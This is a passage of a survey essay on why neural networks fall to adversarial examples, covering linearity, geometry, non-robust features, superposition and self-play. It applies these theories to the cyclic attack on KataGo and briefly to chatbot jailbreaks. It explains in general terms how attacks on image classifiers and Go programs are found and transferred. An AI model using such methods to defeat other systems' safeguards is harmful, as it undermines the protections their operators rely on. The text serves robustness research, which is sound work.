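Scaling studies measure how failures change as systems grow, but we can't tell whether a trend will continue without knowing what causes it. Researchers have proposed several theories of why a system that does well on ordinary inputs fails on very similar ones. Most of these theories concern image classifiers. Games need a separate theory because a Go opponent can change the board only by making legal moves.

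### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to their inputs in too simple a way. Researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular and their answers changed erratically between training examples.

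Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most e. The most damaging choice is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by

shift = e · m · n

In a photograph with 150,528 colour values, nobody could see a change of one level out of 255 in each value. If the model's weights have an average size of 0.01, those changes can shift its score for "dog" by 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. Under the standard logistic formula for turning scores into probabilities, that is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%.

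Random changes to an input mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input value goes up or down one level at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than if changes of the same size were designed to push it in one direction. This is why a classifier can cope with heavy noise and still fail on a much fainter designed change.

The formula may overstate the problem for large images because it holds the weight size fixed. If training instead keeps the sum of the squared weights constant, quadrupling the number of inputs only doubles the shift.

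Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. To test whether deep networks could be attacked as if they were linear, the researchers calculated the best direction to change each pixel once, then took a single step. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. People can still read digits altered this much. Training on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

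The success of a one-step attack suggests that networks are roughly linear near ordinary images, though other causes could also contribute. A linear model cannot give a constant answer around each training example and also give different answers to different examples. A deep network with enough units can, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so. On this theory, a larger network trained in the ordinary way should stay vulnerable, but a better training method could fix the weakness.

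The theory also implies that larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* by shrinking the same photographs to a range of sizes. Attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose, across various network designs, including some built for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions. The team leaves open whether the networks or the geometry of the data causes this.

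### Rare errors lie close to almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether, for any model that makes a few errors, most inputs must lie close to one of them. They invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, given as a list of 500 numbers. The point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the model has to tell which.

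Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. To keep the errors as far as possible from all the other points, they should form a single round cap, like the ice at one of the Earth's poles. In three dimensions, most of the sphere is a long way from such a cap. In 500 dimensions, a point's position along the line through the pole is one coordinate among 500, and their squares have to add up to 1. That coordinate is therefore nearly always close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. The cap holding 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations out, so its distance from a typical point is about

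2.33 / √500 = 0.10

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so by comparison the errors are very close to almost everything.

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only about doubles the distance an attacker has to go, to 4.75/√500, or about 0.21. One of the team's networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. In a further test, networks of three designs all came close to the theoretical limit, so a better design would have helped little unless it also reduced the error rate.

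The theorem does not constrain a perfect classifier, because such a classifier makes no errors. The team showed that perfection is possible with a simple network that can represent an exact solution to the task. When the network trained on a continuous supply of new points, it found a perfect solution. When it trained on only a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients ended up outside the correct range. The wrong coefficients almost always cancelled out, and the team estimated the error rate at about 1 in 10^20. An attacker could still find points where they did not cancel.

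In another experiment, the training objective itself produced the weak points. The team started this network from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. Its average loss fell further, but its worst-case performance got worse, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, but photographs are not. For handwritten digits, Gilmer's team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a digit classifier to be about five times as robust without making fewer mistakes.

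Later theorems cover more kinds of data, and one applies even to perfect classifiers, but they assume that each class of images is spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the possible images that shrinks rapidly as resolution rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

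A newer version of the geometric argument concerns the shape of the network's categories rather than that of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a network confidently labels "cat" and estimated how many independent directions they vary in. They estimated about 3,060 directions for an ordinary classifier of tiny photographs with 3,072 colour values, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A category that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of dogs.

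The theory predicts that more robust networks should have categories with fewer dimensions, and the team found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had categories with far more dimensions than the photographs. The comparison with people is less certain, because the team measured existing photographs and not all the images people would accept. People would still see a cat in a photograph with any pattern of faint static added, so their category must also have far more than 20 dimensions.

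### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In the geometric theories, the errors near an image are accidents. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that many of these errors come from patterns that help to classify images but that people cannot see.

Consider a task with two classes, where the correct label y is 1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from an image x, such as how furry it looks. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point towards the right label. It is robust if

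average over images x of [minimum over permitted changes d of y · f(x + d)]

is also above zero, meaning that it still helps after an attacker has done the worst. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it all the same.

To test whether such features exist, the team slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10 so that a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. For example, an image that still looked like a cat to people might be altered so that the network classified it as a dog, and then labelled "dog". The team trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the team chose the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

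In a stricter version, every image in a class had the same wrong label, so all the cats were labelled "dogs", for example. A network that learned from what people can see would then call real cats dogs and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned to recognise real dogs largely from faint patterns that the alterations had added to pictures of cats.

The online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh argued that the alterations might also carry traces of features people do use. Such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version he examined. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but said the stricter version guards against it, because its visible features point to the wrong label.

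Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images with wrong labels and found that it, too, could classify ordinary images. He concluded that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this supports their view, because a model can learn from mistakes only if they reflect useful features.

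Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built image alterations that fool one network while ten others still give the right answer. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered images with shifted labels scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful and are flaws of a single network.

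Nakkiran also produced weak points in a task with no hidden patterns. A network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed after changes of 0.01. Stopping training early avoided the problem.

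Engstrom and colleagues argue that removing a network's flaws will not be enough to prevent attacks, since an attacker can still reverse the useful patterns. They never claimed that these patterns explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

The useful patterns probably matter more for attacks on commercial models, because those attacks depend on transfer between models and Nakkiran's did not transfer. If so, higher accuracy on ordinary photographs will not remove the weakness, and may even come from using more of these patterns. The experiments with human viewers suggest that people also respond to some of them, but much more weakly.

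The idea also fits Go reasonably well. If David Wu's hypothesis about liberty counting is right, KataGo relies on a rule that nearly always works but that an opponent can exploit.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Developers can train a network to ignore fragile patterns, but it may then lose useful information. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this loss is unavoidable in a simple setting.

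An invented example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose one cue gives the right answer 90% of the time and small changes cannot affect it. There are also 10,000 weak cues, each equal to 0.03 times the correct label (1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak cue is almost useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The signal of 0.03 is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

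An attacker who can shift each weak cue by 0.06 turns 0.03 into −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that ignores the weak cues is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can reach 99.9% without an attack and 90% under one, because the attack makes the weak cues look exactly as they would for the opposite label. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) uses an example of this type to show that the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains even with infinite data and the best possible classifier.

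Early measurements also suggested that more accurate models are easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a formula to the results. By that formula, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is only about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60%. These models were undefended, so the pattern doesn't show how accurate a robust model could be.

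Real tasks may not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar setting where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. People name everyday objects accurately and are hard to fool with small changes to an image, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust information for that task. Go doesn't force the choice either, because perfect play is also robust.

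### Smooth fits need larger networks

A network resists small changes if its output varies smoothly. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take far more parameters than merely fitting them. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the result in this form, leaving out minor factors:

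L is at least about s · √(n · d / p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input, and p is the number of parameters. The labels must contain some random error, and s measures how much of that error the network has fitted along with the real pattern.

To keep L, which measures how sharply a network's output can change with its input, from growing large, the number of parameters p has to be about the number of training examples n times the number of values in each, d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need roughly 154 million parameters, although about 50,000 could be enough just to fit the labels. With a hundredth of the parameters needed for a smooth fit, L would be at least ten times as large. Nakkiran's black and white images are a small-scale case of this problem, because a network that fits a few wrong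 labels among many right ones has to change its answer abruptly.

The factor of d depends on an assumption called isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and proves a weaker bound for arbitrary data, √(n/p), which does not depend on d. This bound does not show that smoothness needs more than about one parameter per example. If photographs vary in only a few dozen directions, the true requirement could be much closer to that than to 154 million.

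The law sets a minimum size for a smooth network. A larger network could be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce a smooth one. The theory therefore predicts that scale makes robustness possible, but that achieving it depends on the training method. This is consistent with the slow gains from larger defended classifiers.

### More features than dimensions

A neural network layer with 20 units can represent 20 features, such as "fur" or "wheel", along perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can fit in many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

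Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. In a normal picture only one or two of them are present, so they add 0.1 or 0.2 to the signal for "dog", which the network learns to ignore. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, the same signal as a real dog. The alteration can look like noise because it consists of many faint features unrelated to dogs. An attacker can also repeat this at each layer.

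Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them the networks stored, and the more vulnerable the networks became. Vulnerability dipped only when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made networks store fewer features per unit, so vulnerability and the number of stored features affect each other.

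Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network, so the researchers compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that had received adversarial training of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal signals from a few features at a time. The signals of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

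This evidence is much weaker than the toy results, since adversarial training might make the signals simpler for another reason. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they rely on such stand-ins and cannot say how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. Even among the toy networks, adversarially trained ones were often more robust than others with the same amount of superposition, so superposition did not fully explain the differences in robustness. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also found that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability in artificial settings, but this does not establish how much it contributes in real networks.

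Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the main cause, a network must give up some of the capacity that overlapping features provide in order to be robust. A larger network would have more room to space its features out, but ordinary training would probably fill that room with more features instead.

### Self-play and cycles among strong players

None of these theories explains why playing millions of games against an equal opponent leaves KataGo so vulnerable. Fictitious play, a form of self-play that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s, would not. In it, a player repeatedly finds the best reply to the whole record of past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the overall mix of strategies in that record approaches one that nobody can exploit.

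Rock-paper-scissors shows why the whole record matters. A player who only learns to beat the latest version of itself cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Each version always beats the one before it but has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. With fictitious play, the record after five rounds could be one rock, two papers and two scissors. The best reply to a player who picks at random from that record is scissors, which gains only 0.2 per game on average. As the record grows, the three shares approach a third each and the gain approaches zero.

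Self-play in practice differs from this in two ways that matter for Go. The proof requires an exact best reply in every round, while a Go program makes many small adjustments that improve its results against an opponent much like itself. The proof also assumes that a best reply accounts for every possible position, while KataGo learns only from positions reached in its own games, which almost never include an attack on a large ring.

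Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player could follow a fixed strategy that no opponent could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every fixed choice loses to another. KataGo's weakness is an avoidable error of judgement that self-play did not correct.

Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to fade among strong players. They compared the strategies of a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among players of that skill. The top is widest at middling levels, where there are many different ways to play fairly well, and narrows towards perfect play.

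The narrow tip follows from the definition of exploitability. If both players take each colour equally often, an opponent can win at most (1 + e)/2 of games against a player whose exploitability is e, or 55% when e is 0.1. Players this close to perfect play cannot lose badly to anyone, so any cycles among them must involve only small winning margins.

KataGo is nowhere near perfect play. The cyclic adversary wins 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.94 or more. At ten million visits, the adversary still wins 72%, which implies an exploitability of about 0.44. The Go results therefore don't contradict the argument about near-perfect play, but they refute the further assumption that a superhuman program must be close to it. Beating every human shows how well a program does against people and programs that play in familiar ways, but it is little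 evidence of how close the program is to perfect play.

The cycle of KataGo, its adversary and human novices also doesn't fit the spinning-top model, because it connects players of very different skill, while the model's cycles are among players of similar skill. A single measure of skill can predict the outcome of nearly all ordinary games and still fail for an opponent trained to find the exceptions.

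### Unavoidable, costly or a fault of training

The theories differ on how much improving AI systems could reduce their weak points. The table sorts them by what would follow if each were the main explanation.

| Weak points would be | Theory | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | Rare errors lie close to most inputs | Some errors remain, and the data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere |
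| Unavoidable without losing accuracy | Accuracy and robustness conflict | The best predictions need cues that an attacker can reverse |
| Costly to remove | Smooth fits need more parameters | The labels contain errors, and the data satisfy isoperimetry |
| Costly to remove | Networks store overlapping features | Superposition causes most of the weakness in real networks |
| A fault of present training | Many small changes add up | Training can find the resistant networks that are possible in principle |
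| A fault of present training | Networks use patterns people ignore | The remaining patterns are good enough for the task |
| A fault of present training | Practical self-play misses best replies | A wider range of opponents would expose the errors |

The theory that weak points are unavoidable fits these systems least well. Real photographs don't meet the conditions of the geometric theorems, digit classifiers could become more robust at their current error rates, and Go has a perfect strategy even if nobody can compute it.

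The theories in which training causes the weak points have the best experimental support. In several of these studies, altering only the training data or objective changed how robust the networks were. For example, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

Even if training is to blame for weak points, fixing them still takes substantial resources. A network that gives up fragile patterns may need more parameters or more data to recover the accuracy it loses, and someone has to find opponents that expose a Go program's weak points so that it can train against them. Developers who are rewarded for average performance have little reason to do either, so weak points could last through many generations of stronger systems even if no theorem makes them unavoidable.

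## Whether the cases show lasting gaps or a separate robustness problem

None of the well-supported theories implies that weak points must last forever, so the dispute depends on what people can infer from the Go and image results. Few of the people involved think the cases show only a lasting gap or only a separate robustness problem. The researchers who attacked KataGo make most of the arguments for a lasting gap, but they also concede many of the other side's points.

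### Capability without robustness

Wang and colleagues asked whether improving a system's average-case performance also improves its worst-case performance. If it did, developers could make systems robust by making them stronger. The team concluded from KataGo's losses that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness will take dedicated effort. They also expected the result to extend to many other systems, since language models, for example, were still worse than people at many tasks.

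The team acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned only from its own games, whereas a language model has at least read descriptions of many known mistakes.

Their conclusion also fits the separate-problem reading. If robustness requires separate work, a system can lack it while its competence keeps growing. The lasting-gap reading requires the further claim that KataGo loses because it has not learned something about Go.

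### A concept almost learned

The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo did not robustly learn the concepts of liberties and living groups. It learned "something pretty similar" that worked in training but failed under attack. Go has few concepts, and much of the author's own progress as a player came from learning to recognise these two. The author had been certain that any program as strong as AlphaGo would have learned them robustly.

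The explainer presents this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts fit the world best. One commenter agreed, arguing that KataGo had learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but is not identical to it. The commenter considered this serious evidence against the hypothesis because the concept of liberties seems so clear and the game's rules are so simple.

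David Wu replied that ordinary games contain almost nothing to distinguish the real concept from the running total he thinks KataGo learned, so a slight difference in how easy they are to learn can determine which one a network learns. On this account, KataGo learned a rule that was reasonable given the poor evidence in those games.

People also draw false conclusions from limited examples, so the difficulty of correcting such an error is better evidence of a gap than the error itself. A child who has only multiplied whole numbers above one may decide that multiplying always makes a number bigger, but a few examples with fractions usually correct the rule. KataGo trained on ring positions for more than a year and still lost when the ring was larger.

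Tseng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples where the shape decides the game. This goes slightly too far, because breaking a ring strongly changed the signals in a few channels of KataGo's network. The network responds to the shape but incorrectly evaluates how it affects the group's safety.

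The explainer leaves open how bad the problem is. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The results of the later experiments fall between these possibilities, since they include one new kind of mistake and many variations on the old one.

### From a favourable game to harder settings

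Tseng and colleagues argue that if nobody can make a program robust in Go, where moves are limited and programs are vastly superhuman, open-ended tasks will probably be harder. In a July 2024 Scientific American article, Adam Gleave applied this argument to chatbots. If researchers could not solve the problem in Go, he saw little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give out information its developers trained it to withhold. Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who was not an author of the study, called it "some of the strongest evidence to date" that making advanced models behave robustly is hard.

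Go is a favourable setting for defence in the respects that Tseng's team lists, but less favourable in others. A Go program has to answer every move by itself, whereas a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request or ask a person for help. The company that runs a chatbot can also limit how often someone tries an attack, watch for repeated attempts and update the model. Tseng's team names two main shortcomings in Go, which are that defences do not generalise efficiently and that training lacks diversity. The second may be less of a problem for chatbots, which learn from far more varied material.

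The Go result is therefore a poor measure of how hard it will be to achieve robustness in other domains. It does show that a system can be superhuman without being robust, even in a game where players constantly try to beat each other.

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was more cautious in the same Scientific American article. He thought the study left serious doubt about how to build AI agents that people can trust, but he called it superficial to infer that people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time. He thought the main lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today". Nobody in the article argues outright that the cases show a separate robustness problem, and Zhang comes closest by declining to infer a lasting human advantage.

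### What writers on jaggedness take from these cases

Morris and colleagues argue that jaggedness is a structural property of current AI, citing the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples. They conclude that the frontier of AI capability "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They do not use the Go attack in this argument.

The 2013 study only weakly supports that conclusion. It showed that a deliberate search can find images that fool a network, whereas Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness using scores on ordinary tests. Their index depends only on the spread of those scores, so a model that scored two standard deviations above the human average on every test would have an index of zero, meaning perfectly smooth, even if an attacker could fool it with almost any photograph.

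Toner connects lasting gaps and robustness more directly, although she discusses neither Go nor altered images. She thinks AI may keep improving and still "keep sucking in important ways", partly because some users, such as militaries, face adversaries trying to make the system fail, while others, such as scientists using AI for their own research, don't. She accepts that models are becoming somewhat harder to hack, but points out that these two kinds of users still get very different value from the same system.

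By this definition, a lack of robustness is one kind of unevenness, so the dispute is partly about what counts as being able to do a task. In Go, the opponent tries to make you lose, and the cyclic attack uses only legal moves, so a program that loses to it has failed at Go. Naming the object in a photograph doesn't normally involve an opponent, so it is more reasonable to treat resistance to altered images as a separate requirement.

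### Every imperfect player has a losing line

Researchers could have known before any experiment that some strategy would beat KataGo more often than it could beat a perfect player. Only a perfect player has an exploitability of zero, and KataGo misses wins even in small endgame puzzles that a computer can solve. Every human champion is exploitable for the same reason. Such a strategy would exist whether the cases show lasting gaps or a separate robustness problem, so finding one doesn't favour either reading.

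Some exploits are trivial. For example, a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. Another simple method is to find a game the program lost and repeat the winner's moves, which reveals little beyond one bad sequence.

A memorised game is fragile, because the program may vary its play. Suppose that the program has to make 125 moves, and that on each one there is a 95% chance that it repeats what it did before. The chance that it repeats the whole game is

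0.95^125 = 0.0016

or about 1 in 600. The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman KataGo, so it must work across many different positions. In the discussion under the explainer, one of the study's authors wrote that, as far as the team knew, this was the first exploit to beat top programs consistently without repeating particular sequences, even when those programs searched substantially.

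Wang and colleagues had expected any remaining weak spots to be hard to find, because self-play should already have exposed the easy ones. This one was hard to find, since people had studied KataGo for years without exploiting it. But once the adversary found it, a strong amateur could learn to use it from game records.

An error is more serious if it does more damage, if the exploit works more widely and if a person would have avoided the loss. By these standards, KataGo's misjudgement of rings is much more serious than its half-point endgame mistakes.

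Even a comparison with human players requires limits on which opponents count. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that is much stronger than the program but resigns as soon as it detects a person making the moves. A person who took over from the program would always do better, but this would show nothing about how well either understands Go. The team therefore judges human robustness against a specified set of opponents, which in the Go experiments are those that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and query access to the program.

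### A frozen victim and a patient attacker

The attackers could train against a frozen copy of KataGo, which nobody can do with a professional Go player. The lack of a known trick against professionals is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

People look for weaknesses in one another, often with money at stake. Chess players prepare openings for particular opponents, and fraudsters learn which stories work on which victims. People are exploitable too, but no known method lets a beginner beat a Go champion game after game. This is slight evidence that people lack a weakness as severe as KataGo's, although there have been far fewer attempts to find one in human players.

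Access to a frozen copy also mattered more for finding the attack than for using it. Kellin Pelrine learned the idea from the adversary's games and used it to beat an online bot whose network he could not inspect. So the size of the search cannot explain why the trick is so simple once someone knows it.

Memory is harder to classify. A professional would probably learn from the first such loss, while KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it. Someone who sees robustness as a separate problem can say that KataGo lacks an update mechanism, which developers could add without changing how well it plays. Someone who sees a lasting gap can reply that learning from a single loss is part of understanding Go, so KataGo's understanding is incomplete.

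### Good average results and unnatural inputs

KataGo still usually plays exceptionally well, and its critics don't dispute this. Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started to call such programs "typically superhuman". Wu similarly described them as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

A program's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who use the cyclic attack. If one opponent in 100 uses it, KataGo still wins 98.9% of its games. If half do, the same program wins about 51%. A good average record reliably predicts future results only while the mix of opponents stays the same, and publishing an exploit can change that mix.

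Deliberately altered images are a clearer case of inputs that ordinary use would almost never produce, because the effects of designed changes add up while those of random changes mostly cancel out. Someone who uses an image classifier only to sort holiday photographs can reasonably ignore the risk.

The cause of the failure may still affect ordinary use. If networks rely on faint patterns that people ignore, they also do so in unaltered photographs, where the patterns will sometimes lead them to the wrong answer. The sharp fall in errors on difficult natural photographs suggests that this reliance has not stopped progress. Treating robustness as a separate problem therefore fits how often altered-image failures occur, but those failures may still stem from what the networks learned.

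Tseng and colleagues think image classifiers probably also fail their human standard, because researchers suspect that small changes to an image hardly affect people. They note that researchers are still investigating whether this is true.

### The two weaknesses compared

The table compares the cyclic attack with small, deliberate alterations to images.

| Question | Cyclic attack in Go | Altered images |
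|---|---|---|
| Can a novice see the error? | Often. The saving moves are usually simple, and an amateur can avoid the loss almost every time | Yes, on ordinary photographs. On tiny, blurry ones, alterations sometimes fool people too |
| Does it occur without an attacker? | Very rarely. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games | Almost never through random noise. Models also misread some unaltered photographs |
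| Does it transfer? | Weakly for an adversary trained only on KataGo (3.5% and 6.1% of games), but people have adapted it to several programs | Often. One attack made on open models succeeded against six commercial models 61% to 82% of the time |
| Does a patch generalise? | Poorly. After training on rings, KataGo lost 75% of games to an adversary using a larger one | Partly. The best defended classifiers still misclassify about 25% to 29% of images under attack |
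| Do people share it? | Nobody has shown that they do, but nobody can search a person for weaknesses in the same way | Slightly. With the smallest changes, people chose the intended answer in 52% of trials and a network in 85% |

In Go, the best evidence for a gap in competence is that the patches were narrow, and the best evidence for a separate robustness problem is that such rings of stones are rare in normal games.

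Defences for images generalise better than this. Researchers test a defended classifier on new photographs with newly calculated alterations, and the best ones still classify most of them correctly. A poster in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had suggested the opposite, that image defences protect only against the exact noise used in training, while Go programs could, the poster hoped, learn each type of mistake properly. So far, training on rings has generalised less well than the poster hoped.

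The comparison isn't exact, because people who defend image models also choose a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Their models may fail against larger changes, while the Go attacker can use any legal move.

When an attack developed against one system also works on another, this suggests that their failures share a cause, which is consistent with both readings. Similar training could give many models the same mistaken concept, or leave them all without protection from the same attack. Altered images also have a small effect on people, which is more informative because it suggests that people and networks differ partly in degree.

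### From failed defences to permanent unevenness

The argument that no defence has worked so far is much stronger for images than for Go. Researchers have worked on image defences for more than a decade and published thousands of papers on them. In Go, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. Even if one defence in five would work, three chosen at random would all fail about half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. Tseng and colleagues also chose fairly simple methods, so their three were not a random sample.

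Defenses have also made some progress. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute to reach a given win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original. They thought that much more adversarial training might raise the compute needed until exploiting KataGo became impractical. The next update did not increase the compute needed in the same way, so the trend is uncertain. Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible, through either training on many more attacks or significant changes to its design.

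A larger problem with the inference is that failed defences show that attackers can still find cases a system handles badly, whereas unevenness usually means differences in how well it does on ordinary tasks. A model's scores on ordinary tasks could become more even every year while attackers kept succeeding against it. To show that ordinary unevenness will persist, researchers need evidence from ordinary use, such as mistakes caused by an irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem.

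Exploitable blind spots are better evidence that uneven ability persists if unevenness includes performance in hostile settings, as it does in Toner's account. Every successful attack is then direct evidence of unevenness today. But it doesn't show how long the unevenness will last, because developers may not yet have tried the methods most likely to reduce it.

### From successful patches to a complete cure

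One could draw the opposite inference because developers have fixed many particular weaknesses. Go programs also used to mishandle a complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. One of the researchers behind the attack wrote in the discussion under the explainer that targeted countermeasures had stopped players from using this sequence, or ladders, to beat top programs consistently. Another commenter called the cyclic attack good news because researchers had used AI to find a hidden weakness that developers could now remove.

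Some of these repairs, such as KataGo's separate ladder calculation and the rule against early passing, work around the network's judgement. They can make a program safer without closing the gap in what its network has learned.

Fixing every known weakness also would not show how many unknown ones remain. If independent searches kept finding the same few weaknesses, there would probably be few others that were easy to find. But most of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained started from one that already attacked rings, so it is unsurprising that they found more attacks on rings. Only two started from a version that had not yet learned to attack rings. One learned to do so anyway, and the other found the gift attack. Two searches are too few to estimate how many weaknesses remain, especially since both started from the same network.

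The poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested only that the obvious weaknesses may run out, and accepted that a program will always miss something until it plays perfectly. If so, a determined attacker would still have weaknesses to find.

Some people expect AI systems to fix their own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. Toner describes a similar hope that once AI can automate AI research, it will become good at whatever it is still bad at.

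For this to work, the system must first find its weaknesses. KataGo's own estimates often showed no danger until just before the ring was captured, but a separate adversary found the error without being told to look for rings. A more capable system could run such searches against itself and train on the results. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took far more computing than training the defences, so the search would have to become much more efficient before it could cover more than a small share of the possible mistakes.
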